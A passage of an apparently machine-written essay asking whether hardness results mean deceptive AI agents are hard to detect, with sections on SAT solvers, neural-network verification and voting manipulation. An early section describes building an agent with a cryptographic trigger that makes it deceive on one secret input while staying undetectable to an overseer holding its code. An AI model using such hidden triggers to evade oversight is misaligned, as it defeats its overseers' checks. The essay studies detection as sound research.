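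Smoothed analysis is another way to move beyond the worst case without specifying a full distribution. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some specially built inputs. It measures the expected running time when an adversary picks the worst instance it can, knowing that a little random noise will then be added to the instance's numbers. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time by this measure, so its bad inputs are isolated, and small random changes usually make them fast to solve. Such a result would help an overseer only if real agents contain noise that their designer does not control.

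### What cryptography assumes

A cryptographer needs hard instances that come with their answers. To make one with a one-way function f, they pick a random x, compute y = f(x), and ask for any input that f maps to y. Finding such an input has to be infeasible for almost every x, because a code that an attacker can break for 1% of keys is not secure. In Pessiland, every candidate for f is easy to reverse on most inputs, so instances generated together with their answers are usually easy to solve.

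In 1979, Abraham Lempel described an encryption scheme that is NP-hard to break in the worst case but insecure because it is easy to break on average.

If one-way functions exist, we can state an average-case theorem about deception. Johan Håstad and colleagues showed how to turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator G can turn a random n-bit seed into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from truly random ones. An agent's maker tosses a coin. On heads, the maker picks a random seed s and sets y = G(s), and on tails, picks 2n random bits as y. The agent's program contains y, and the agent deceives exactly when the bits it observes are a seed that G turns into y.

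If the coin lands heads, the agent deceives on input s, and its maker knows this. If it lands tails, the agent almost certainly never deceives, because G can produce at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings. With n = 100, the chance that a random y has any seed is at most 2^(−100). An efficient detector that did noticeably better than guessing could tell G's output from random bits, which is impossible by assumption. This is true even if the overseer has the agent's complete program. The overseer can still refuse every agent that contains such a lock.

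*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This kind of limit is stronger than an NP-hardness theorem because every fast detector fails on about half the instances from a source that anyone could build, rather than just on some instances.

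The existence of one-way functions is also a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse, and any particular candidate function could be broken at any time. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" in November 2026 that AI labs were holding back major cryptographic results.

### What a theorem about real agents would need

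Proving an average-case theorem about the agents that overseers meet would require a distribution over those agents and the situations they face, and nobody has one. Impagliazzo makes the general point that the distributions that real problem instances come from are often hard to characterise, so analysing a mathematically convenient distribution may not show how hard a problem is in practice.

A training procedure with a random starting point defines a distribution over agents, and a developer could sample from it by training repeatedly. But each sample is expensive, developers keep changing the procedure, and nobody can describe the resulting agents precisely enough to prove much about them. The situations change too, because they come from users, who keep finding new uses for their agents. Whether training produces hard instances at all is a separate question.

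The existing NP-hardness proofs cannot fill this gap, because a reduction transfers average-case hardness only under an extra condition. In Levin's theory, the reduction may produce each instance more often than the target distribution does by at most a polynomial factor. A reduction that turns random formulas into formula-guarded agents meets this condition only if such agents are reasonably common among real ones. If only a 2^(−100) fraction of real agents are formula-guarded, a detector can fail on every one of them and still work almost perfectly on average.

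To be useful, the theorem would also have to set separate limits on the share of deceptive agents that a detector misses and the share of honest agents that it flags. If one agent in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that calls every agent honest is right 99.9% of the time. By a standard that tolerates 0.1% errors, the problem is then easy on average, even though this detector never catches a deceiver.

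## Why solvers succeed on many NP-hard problems

Nobody can yet describe the distribution of real agents, so the best evidence of how hard detection would be in practice comes from NP-hard problems that people already solve. Of these, satisfiability has the longest record. Engineers translate questions about hardware and software into logical formulas and give them to SAT solvers, programs that look for an assignment that makes a formula true or prove that none exists. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, note that solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses.

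A typical hardware check tests whether two circuits ever give different outputs for the same input, for example after an engineer has simplified one of them. The formula has a variable for every wire. For an AND gate with inputs x and y and output z, the clauses (not x or not y or z), (x or not z) and (y or not z) make z true exactly when x and y are both true. Further clauses require the two circuits' outputs to differ. A satisfying assignment then describes an input that exposes a bug. If no such assignment exists, the circuits agree on every input. Whether an agent ever deceives is a question of the same form, and in both cases the hoped-for answer is no.

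### Clause learning on a small formula

Most solvers for such formulas use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which dates from the mid-1990s. Take a formula with five variables and four clauses:

- Clause 1: (not a or not c or d)
- Clause 2: (not a or not d or e)
- Clause 3: (not c or not d or not e)
- Clause 4: (b or c or e)

A solver might proceed as follows:

1. **Decide.** It guesses that a is true, then that b is true, then that c is true.
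2. **Propagate.** With a and c true, clause 1 can only hold if d is true. Clause 2 then requires e to be true.
3. **Meet a conflict.** Clause 3 fails, because c, d and e are all true.
4. **Learn a clause.** The solver traces the conflict back. Clause 2 needs e unless a or d is false, and clause 3 forbids e unless c or d is false. Together they imply (not a or not c or not d). Combining this with clause 1 in the same way removes d and leaves (not a or not c).
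5. **Jump back.** The guess about b played no part in the conflict, so the solver undoes both c and b and keeps a. The learned clause now forces c to be false.

If the solver then guesses that b is true and d is false, every clause holds, whatever the value of e.

The learned clause rules out 8 of the 32 possible assignments at once. In a larger formula, a solver might make 50 unrelated guesses between a and c. If it only backtracked, it could run into the same conflict for each of the 2^50 combinations of those guesses. With the learned clause, it never makes a and c true together again.

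Step 4 uses the resolution rule from the previous section, so on an unsatisfiable formula the learned clauses form a resolution proof. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, point out that a CDCL solver therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof, however it chooses its guesses.

### What solvers can and cannot do

In the 2025 SAT Competition, the best single-core solver solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, and the best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 62 of the 400 as having unknown answers when the organisers chose them. The competition tries to collect challenging formulas, so its success rates probably understate how well solvers do in everyday use.

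A solver got credit for answering "unsatisfiable" only if a separate program could check its proof. The checkers had up to 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours). Codel and colleagues report that checking takes roughly as long as solving. Unsatisfiable formulas need not have short proofs, but many that arise in practice have proofs a computer can find and check within hours.

SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe, gives the main results of the 2026 competition:

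| Track | Time limit per formula | Maximum processor time | Formulas solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 1 core | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | 200 seconds | 160,000 seconds | 301 |

The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed 300 to 600 formulas in the main track. The cloud winner could use 32 times as much processor time as the main-track winner but solved only 25 more formulas. Parallel solvers waste some processor time, which could partly explain the small gain, but the gain would also be small if the remaining formulas were far beyond the reach of current methods.

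Zulkoski and colleagues note that crafted formulas are often very hard for CDCL solvers despite being much smaller than industrial ones. One that defeats these solvers is a pigeonhole formula that encodes the task of putting 21 pigeons into 20 holes with no two in the same hole. It has 420 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole, and 4,221 clauses. The task is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of holes.

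These formulas are easy for other methods. The pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver can add clauses that rule out arrangements differing only by a swap of pigeons, which makes a short proof possible. Adding the right kind of reasoning can therefore make an instance easy even if it is hard for every resolution-based solver. The solver that won the main track in 2026 combines a CDCL solver called Kissat with Satsuma, a tool for exploiting symmetries like the one among the pigeons.

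Solvers also do badly on large unsatisfiable random formulas, for the reason given in the previous section. Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy (2017) remark in *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* that solvers that do well on industrial formulas do badly on random ones, and vice versa. Zulkoski and colleagues had to take random formulas for comparison from the 2007 and 2009 competitions, because those from recent competitions were too difficult for CDCL solvers.

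Cryptographic formulas are hard for a different reason. To find an input on which the previous section's cryptographically locked agent deceives, a solver would have to work backwards through a circuit that people designed to be hard to reverse. People also design the circuits in a hardware check, but not with that aim.

### Attempts to explain the success

Moshe Vardi, a logician and computer scientist, wrote in 2014 that nobody understood why the heuristics in modern solvers are so effective. Researchers have since tested several explanations, mostly by looking for structure that is common to industrial formulas but absent from random ones.

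One possible explanation is community structure. If a formula is drawn as a network that links variables appearing in the same clause, the variables in industrial formulas tend to form groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. Modularity measures how much stronger this grouping is than chance would produce, and is close to 1 when the groups are almost separate. Zulkoski and colleagues found an average modularity of 0.75 in formulas from applications and 0.14 in random ones.

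A formula can have high modularity and still be hard. We can construct one by writing out any hard formula ten times, with different variables in each copy. The copies have no links between them, so the modularity is at least 1 − 1/10, or 0.9, and with 100 copies it is at least 0.99. But the combined formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is. Mull, Fremont and Seshia use a version of this argument to prove that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. Their version also links all the variables within each copy, which extends the result to four other measures of community structure.

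Copying is artificial, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas with communities. Their generator divides the variables into equal groups and builds most clauses from variables in the same group. Unsatisfiable formulas of this kind almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs if there are fewer than about n^(1/10) groups, where n is the number of variables. Ignoring constants, that is only about four groups for a million variables. But with four groups and 95% of clauses inside them, the expected modularity is at least 0.70, close to the average for real applications. Experiments suggested that formulas with many more groups are hard too. Community structure may still help solvers, but it can't be the whole explanation for their success.

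Another candidate is a small backdoor set, which is a set of variables whose values make the rest of the formula easy to solve, for example by propagation alone. The term is unrelated to backdoors hidden in AI models. A solver given a backdoor set of 20 variables would need to try only about a million combinations of values, however long the formula.

A backdoor set can be a small fraction of a formula's variables and still be far too large to search exhaustively. In a hardware check on a circuit with 100 inputs and a million wires, the inputs form a natural backdoor set, because setting them determines every other wire by propagation. They are only 0.01% of the variables, but there are 2^100 ways to set them. Earlier work cited by Zulkoski and colleagues found that many satisfiable industrial formulas have "weak" backdoor sets, which make the formula easy only when their variables are set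 to the right values. These sets contained about 1% of the variables, which is 10,000 in a formula with a million.

Zulkoski and colleagues tested these explanations side by side on about 7,000 formulas. They measured several features of each formula and used regression to see how well the features predicted the logarithm of a leading solver's running time. Two of the features have not come up yet:

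- The backbone of a formula is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment.
- Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. Satisfiability is fixed-parameter tractable when treewidth is small.

They also defined a new kind of backdoor set, which takes into account that CDCL solvers learn clauses and often restart their search. The table gives the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in running time that the features account for.

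| Features used | Applications | Crafted puzzles | Software tests from one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| The same, with community structure | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| The same, with the new backdoor sets | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| The same, with weak backdoor sets | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| The same, with backbones | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| The same, with treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
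| Best combination tested | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Formula size alone predicts running time well for the software tests, but even the best combination of measures leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained for the varied formulas from applications. Community structure distinguishes application formulas from random ones, but it is a poor predictor of which application formulas will be slow to solve.

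The rows cover different sets of formulas because some features are very hard to compute, which is why adding a feature sometimes lowers the figure. Zulkoski and colleagues could compute the new backdoor sets for only 420 of the 1,238 application formulas, and even then the sizes they found were only upper bounds on the smallest possible size. Many of these features take longer to compute than the formula takes to solve, so a user can't use them to predict whether a solver will succeed.

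*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Geometry on the Proof Complexity* (Bläsius, Friedrich and colleagues, 2020) takes a more theoretical approach and examines two properties of industrial formulas separately. One is that a few variables appear very often and most appear rarely. The other is locality, which means that clauses tend to connect closely related variables.

Uneven frequencies alone do not make formulas easy to solve. Bläsius and colleagues proved that unsatisfiable random formulas with uneven frequencies almost always need resolution proofs of more than polynomial length, unless the frequencies are so uneven that the formula contains an obvious contradiction.

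In one model of locality, variables and clauses sit at random points in a space, and each clause uses variables near it. If the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, n, large formulas of this kind almost always contain a contradictory set of clauses whose size does not grow with n. A program can find such a set in about n log n steps.

The reason is easiest to see when every clause contains the three variables nearest to it. Of the roughly n^3/6 possible sets of three variables, only about n consist of the three variables nearest to some point in the space, so many clauses share the same three variables. The variables in each clause are negated at random. If all eight patterns of negation occur for one set of three, those clauses form the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula from the first section.

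This may take a very large formula, though. If each set of three has four clauses on average, about one set in 1,700 has all eight patterns. With one clause on average, about one set in 28 million does.

This theorem is compatible with the hardness result for community structure because, as Bläsius and colleagues explain, locality is a stronger property. In the communities that Mull and colleagues studied, two variables are either in the same group or not, whereas locality requires groups within groups at every scale. Bläsius and colleagues say that their model is far from a perfect picture of industrial formulas and does not fully explain why solvers succeed. Some industrial proofs in the 2025 competition were large enough to cause problems for the checkers, so a contradiction among a handful of clauses can't be what makes all of their formulas easy.

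There may be no single explanation. Mull and colleagues think different types of industrial formula are probably easy for different reasons. For an overseer, the success of SAT solvers is therefore good evidence about formulas similar to those that solvers already handle, but there is no reliable test for whether a new type of problem is similar enough.

### Verifying neural networks

Neural network verification is the nearest AI problem with a comparable record. It is also NP-complete, and the best tools use branch and bound, which combines a search over cases with quick estimates that rule out many cases at once.

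Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5)

and suppose that an output of 0.7 or more would trigger a lie. A verifier can prove that this never happens without trying every input:

1. It replaces each ReLU unit by a simpler bound. On this range, relu(x) never exceeds the straight line (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1, and relu(x − 0.5) is never below 0. The output is therefore at most 1, which does not rule out 0.7.
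2. It branches on whether the first unit is active. If x is at most 0, the unit outputs 0, so the network's output is at most 0 and this case is finished.
3. If x is positive, the first unit outputs x. The bound on the network's output is still 1, so the verifier branches again, on the second unit.
4. If x is at most 0.5, the output is x. If x is above 0.5, the output is x − 2(x − 0.5), which equals 1 − x. Either way it is at most 0.5, and the proof is complete.

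With 1,000 undecided units there could be 2^1000 cases, so the method works only if the bounds close most branches early. The bounds play a similar role to propagation in a SAT solver, and one tool, NeuralSAT, also learns clauses from its conflicts.

The field holds an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven tools, and there were 13 a year later. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied widely between types of network:

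| Type of network | Parameters | Instances solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

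When researchers first studied the collision-warning networks in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check. The networks made from 3-SAT formulas closely resemble the one-layer networks in the NP-hardness proof above. Four tools solved all of them, which is possible because the formulas have at most 100 variables.

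A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG16 but only 62% of those for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The gap is partly due to different test conditions. The tools had an average of 20 minutes for each VGG16 instance, and some of these instances allowed only a single pixel to change. They had 100 seconds for each transformer instance, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy ones. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, which makes tight bounds harder to compute.

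Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer instances. The designers had also removed the instances for which they could find a counterexample, and no tool found one in those that remained, so a program that printed "proved" every time would have got the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it proved them all. The SAT Competition already requires proofs that others can check, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

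Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

The questions are also much narrower than "does this agent ever deceive?" For most of the image instances, the solver only has to determine whether small changes to one picture can change the network's answer. One group of instances covers every possible state of a control system, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of them, but those networks take only two to six numbers as input. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs.

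Developers can make networks easier to verify by training them for it, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained with some of the best current methods. A standard network trained to withstand larger changes to the image classified 57% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answers for 35%. Across all six networks, 5% of the 60,000 checks still timed out after 1,000 seconds.

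### Which conditions hold for deception

Solvers do best on problems that come from human engineering. People build a chip from modules they can understand and test separately, and a formula describing the chip may have the same modular structure. A language model's weights come from training, without any such plan, and nobody knows whether they contain structure that a verifier could exploit in the same way.

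Verification can also be harder for one network than for another that behaves identically. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network without changing its outputs, but leaves more of its units undecided, so the verifier has more cases to consider. In 2026, two verifiers still solved all 120 instances in the ReluSplitter benchmark, some of which were unmodified.

However, much of an AI agent is ordinary software written by people, including the code that grants permissions, runs tools and keeps logs. Existing solvers may be able to determine from this code, without analysing the model, whether any sequence of tool calls can change a file without leaving a log entry. The answer would show whether the agent can hide that action, but not whether it is honest.

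The question also has to be exact. A VNN-COMP instance specifies the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs as inequalities. Even so, the organisers had to tighten their rules in 2026 because an allowance for rounding errors let one tool prove a property while another presented an accepted counterexample to it. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception is not yet this exact for language models, because there is no generally accepted way to express "believes" or "intends" as a condition on weights and activations.

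The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP come closest to deception. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the small classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around the numbers for a question and its paraphrases. Such a proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot's reply.

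Solvers' other advantage is benchmarks. SAT competitions (since 1992) and VNN-COMP (since 2020) give developers thousands of instances on which to find their tools' mistakes. With these benchmarks available, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the coding agent Claude Code to build a new verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 instances and came second in VNN-COMP 2026.

Datasets for deception are newer, and their correct labels are harder to establish. Mohsin and Rahman could label the colluders in their committees because they had instructed those members to collude. Labelling an agent as one that never deceives would require a proof that nobody can yet produce.

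Researchers in neural-network verification have a similar problem, because nobody knows the right answer to a hard instance until some tool solves it. The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this by planting counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. In a 2026 competition, the organisers penalised eight of NeuralSAT's answers on the benchmark's 60 instances, although the tool came fourth overall. Overseers could test deception detectors in the same way, but a detector that finds planted deception may still miss deception that arises during training.

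## Voting manipulation, where a worst-case barrier was tested

Researchers in voting theory proposed NP-hardness as a practical defence against manipulation, and others then spent two decades testing whether it worked. Manipulation here means misreporting one's preferences to get a better winner. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives an example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three candidates tie and a wins, which is the worst result for voter 3. If voter 3 ranks b first instead, b wins.

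Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. If there are at least three candidates and voters may have any preferences, a rule that always picks a single winner without using chance can be manipulated, unless one voter always decides the result or some candidate can never win.

### Hardness as protection

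*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) suggested that, despite this theorem, a manipulation does no harm if nobody can compute it. A good rule would therefore make it easy to count the votes and hard to work out a profitable lie.

Many common rules fail this test. Under the Borda count, for example, candidates get more points the higher a voter ranks them. A manipulator who knows the other ballots can put the favourite first, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can go there without beating the favourite. This greedy method finds a successful ballot whenever one exists.

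It does not work for second-order Copeland, a rule similar to tie-breaks used in chess tournaments. A candidate beats a rival if more voters prefer the candidate to that rival, and scores a point for each rival beaten. A tie goes to the candidate whose beaten rivals have the highest total score, so helping one candidate can raise another's tie-break score. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete, by a reduction from a version of 3-SAT in which every variable appears in four clauses.

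The reduction creates two candidates for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and leaves the two tied, so the manipulator's ballot decides which one wins. Each clause also becomes a candidate, who has beaten the three candidates that stand for the clause's parts and trails the manipulator's favourite by three tie-break points. The clause candidate gains a point for each of those three who wins their pair, and catches up only if all three win. If losing a pair means "true", the favourite wins outright exactly when every clause has at least one true part. The reduction turns a formula with 99 variables into an election with 4,292 candidates and about 18 million voters.

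Bartholdi and colleagues would have preferred a voting rule that was dependably hard to manipulate, as a cryptographic code should be hard to break, but they thought complexity theory could not yet provide one. They wrote that effective heuristics would weaken their idea that computational hardness protects elections, and that only experiments could show whether real elections were easy to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites their idea in an analysis of how well AI leaderboards resist rigging.

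John Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved that single transferable vote (STV) is also NP-hard to manipulate. Under this rule, officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices. Australia uses it to elect its House of Representatives. These results hold only when the number of candidates can grow, because with five candidates a single manipulator can try all 120 ballots.

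Weighted votes, as in shareholder meetings, make the problem NP-complete for coalitions even with three candidates. Under the veto rule, each voter vetoes one candidate, and the candidate with the least veto weight wins. Suppose other voters have cast vetoes of weight 13 against a and none against b or c, and a coalition with weights 10, 8, 6 and 4 wants a to win. It has to put at least 14 on each of b and c, which it can do by pairing 10 with 4 and 8 with 6. With weights 10, 8, 8 and 2, the total is the same but no split works. In general, the coalition has to solve the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. The partition problem is hard only when the weights are very large. For 50 members with whole-number weights up to 1,000, building a table of the totals they can reach takes at most about 2.5 million steps.

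### How often manipulation is easy

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, gave a manipulation algorithm for any voting rule under which votes are quick to count. The manipulators cast arbitrary ballots and see who wins. Then, for each other candidate, they all rank that candidate first and the original winner last, and count again. With five candidates, this takes at most five counts, whereas trying every combination of ballots for 20 manipulators would take about 4 × 10^41.

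The algorithm finds every candidate the manipulators can elect if there are exactly two such candidates and the election is weakly monotone. An election is weakly monotone if, whenever the manipulators can elect a candidate, ranking that candidate first and a rival last never elects the rival. If 90% of a voting rule's manipulable elections meet both conditions, the algorithm succeeds on at least 90% of them, so the rule can be hard to manipulate in at most 10%.

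To see how often the conditions hold, Conitzer and Sandholm drew 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting they tested. Each voter's ranking was a noisy version of a "correct" ranking, agreeing with it on each pair of candidates roughly 60% of the time. With three candidates and one manipulator, the share of elections that met the conditions approached 100% for every rule as the number of voters grew. With completely random votes, the share still rose above 70% for all the specific rules. With five candidates, it approached 100% for every rule except STV, perhaps because the test for STV was very conservative. The two-candidate condition is plausible in large elections, where three candidates seldom finish so close together that a few votes could elect any of them.

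In *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) tried to avoid a conveniently easy distribution by defining "junta" distributions, which are meant to concentrate on hard instances. The problem must remain NP-hard on the instances such a distribution can produce, both answers must be reasonably common, and no possible instance may be too improbable. For Borda, veto and similar rules with a fixed number of candidates, they found one junta distribution on which a greedy algorithm rarely fails. They also proved that the algorithm rarely fails on uniformly distributed instances.

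They hoped that success on a junta distribution would predict success on most other reasonable distributions, but acknowledged that their conditions were debatable. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* gives a construction suggesting that the three conditions above are too weak by themselves. It also notes that the results concern how often an algorithm is correct, not average-case complexity in Levin's sense.

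A greedy method can also come close to the best plan when it fails to find it. Conitzer and Walsh describe one for Borda voting in which each manipulator ranks the candidate they want to win first and the others in increasing order of their current scores. It needs at most one more manipulator than the best plan, which is NP-hard to find even for two manipulators.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, studied how often a voter would benefit from casting a random ballot. They chose everyone's preferences uniformly at random, then replaced one randomly chosen voter's ballot with a random one. With three candidates and n voters, the chance that this helps the voter is at least a constant divided by n, for any rule that is far from being a dictatorship and from having only two possible winners. Manipulable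 elections are therefore not negligibly rare. But with three candidates a voter has only six ballots to try, so the theorem does not show that an otherwise hard search for a manipulation is easy.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike, and concluded that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely. Their lower bound on the share of manipulable elections is 10^(−4) ε² / (n³ q^30), where n is the number of voters, q is the number of candidates and ε is the rule's distance from a dictatorship. The bound matters in theory because it shrinks polynomially, but for 1,000 voters, five candidates and ε = 0.1, it guarantees a share of only about 10^(−36).

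### Searching for hard elections

Toby Walsh tested the barrier by running algorithms that either find a manipulation or prove that none exists. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010), a single manipulator tries to elect a randomly chosen candidate under STV. The algorithm simulates the count round by round, and considers two possibilities only when one extra vote would change who is eliminated. The published worst-case bound grows as 1.62^m for m candidates, but the search on uniformly random votes was far shorter:

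| Voters and candidates (of each) | 1.62^m | Mean search steps | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 million | 55 | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 963 | 3 seconds |
| 128 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 159,221 | 177 seconds |

When Walsh fixed the number of voters and varied only the number of candidates, m, the growth in search fitted 1.008^m well. The search grew much faster when both numbers increased, becoming 165 times larger when both doubled from 64 to 128. But a manipulator in such a large election has very little chance of changing the result.

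Real ballots gave similar results. Walsh sampled votes from ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft, and from a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. In almost every one of millions of elections, it was easy to find a manipulation or rule one out.

*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) tested the weighted veto rule on 10,000 three-candidate elections at each setting. Hard cases seemed most likely when a coalition of about √n members faced n other voters, since smaller coalitions usually can't change the result and larger ones usually can. The chance of electing the coalition's favourite was close to 1 − (2/3)e^(−m/√n), where m is now the size of the coalition. With 10,000 other voters, this chance rises from 33% with no coalition to about 75% with 100 members and 97% with 300. Even with coalitions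 of about √n members, the search for a successful manipulation took only a few steps.

In Walsh's explanation, random votes spread the candidates' totals apart, so the coalition usually has either far too little weight or more than enough. It needs an exact split only if its weight falls in a tiny range between the two. He estimated that, for a coalition of m members, the probability of this shrinks roughly as 1/(√m 2^m), which is about 10^(−31) for 100 members, ignoring constants. His argument is heuristic, not a proof, but it agrees with the experiments.

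### What stayed hard

Walsh did find hard elections by building them. In a "hung" election, all the other voters veto the coalition's favourite, and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight. The coalition can win only by splitting its weight exactly in half. Finding such a split takes a long search when the weights have about as many binary digits as the coalition has members, which for 30 members means weights of around a billion. Adding one randomly vetoing voter whose weight is similar to a coalition member's makes the problem easy again.

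Other cases are unsettled. Walsh's STV experiments with coalitions had all members cast the same ballot, and *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh 2009) left open whether coalitions in general face a hard problem in practice. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (Walsh 2010) listed two more rules to study, maximin and ranked pairs, which are also NP-hard to manipulate. Friedgut and colleagues noted that real votes are not uniformly distributed, and that most voters might be unable to find a manipulation even if a few could.

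A rule can also resist manipulation because voters lack information. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods while knowing only part of how others would vote. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks learned to manipulate Borda profitably, but not Instant Runoff, the single-winner form of STV. An ideal manipulator with full information could profit under Instant Runoff too. Even with six candidates, a voter has only 720 possible ballots, so the size of the search was probably not the main obstacle.

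### How far the parallel with detection goes

A manipulator wants to know whether any ballot would elect their favourite, much as an overseer wants to know whether any input would make an agent deceive. Both problems can be NP-hard, but in voting, NP-hardness was a poor guide to how hard manipulation was in the elections that researchers generated or sampled. An NP-hardness theorem about deception is therefore weak evidence that detection will be hard in practice, though the voting experiments are not direct evidence that it will be easy.

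Hardness would have protected honest voters from manipulators, whereas in detection it would protect deceivers from the overseer. Easy typical cases therefore hurt the designers of voting rules but would help an overseer, though an overseer needs a much higher success rate. If a heuristic finds a manipulation in 75% of manipulable elections, hardness has failed as a defence, but a detector that catches 75% of deceptive agents still approves 250 of every 1,000 deceptive agents. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to show that manipulation is not negligible, but it would make a detector useless. Walsh's experiments are more relevant than the theorems about random ballots because his algorithms also proved when no manipulation existed, and an overseer would need the same kind of proof to clear an honest agent.

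Voting and deception instances also come from different sources. People do not normally choose their political preferences to make an election hard to analyse, and Walsh's explanation relies on many voters acting independently. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) discusses models that, like smoothed analysis, combine adversarial choices with chance. A deceptive agent's designer might leave nothing to chance, and then nothing would correspond to the random voter who makes a hung election easy to analyse.

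A voting rule can also be designed to defeat the usual heuristics. Conitzer and Sandholm mention one that counts a ballot only if it includes the solution to a hard factoring problem. They dismiss it as unsatisfactory, and it would shut out honest voters along with manipulators. A cryptographic lock doesn't have this drawback for the maker of a deceptive agent, because the agent can behave normally on every input that doesn't open the lock.

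## Whether the hard instances resemble what AI agents do

The elections that researchers sampled looked little like the elections in the hardness proofs. To find out whether the same is true of deception, we can compare the deceptive agents in the proofs with agents whose behaviour researchers have recorded. Four features matter most to an overseer:

- how the condition for deceiving is encoded
- how many independent choices that condition depends on
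- whether the detector has to answer for every input or for one run
- whether the agent leaves traces other than the deceptive act itself

The formula-guarded agent is extreme in all four respects. Its condition is a logical formula that can depend on any number of hidden bits. The detector has to answer for every setting of those bits. The agent makes one choice and leaves no messages, reasoning or tool calls for an overseer to examine.

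### A rulebook that encodes a formula

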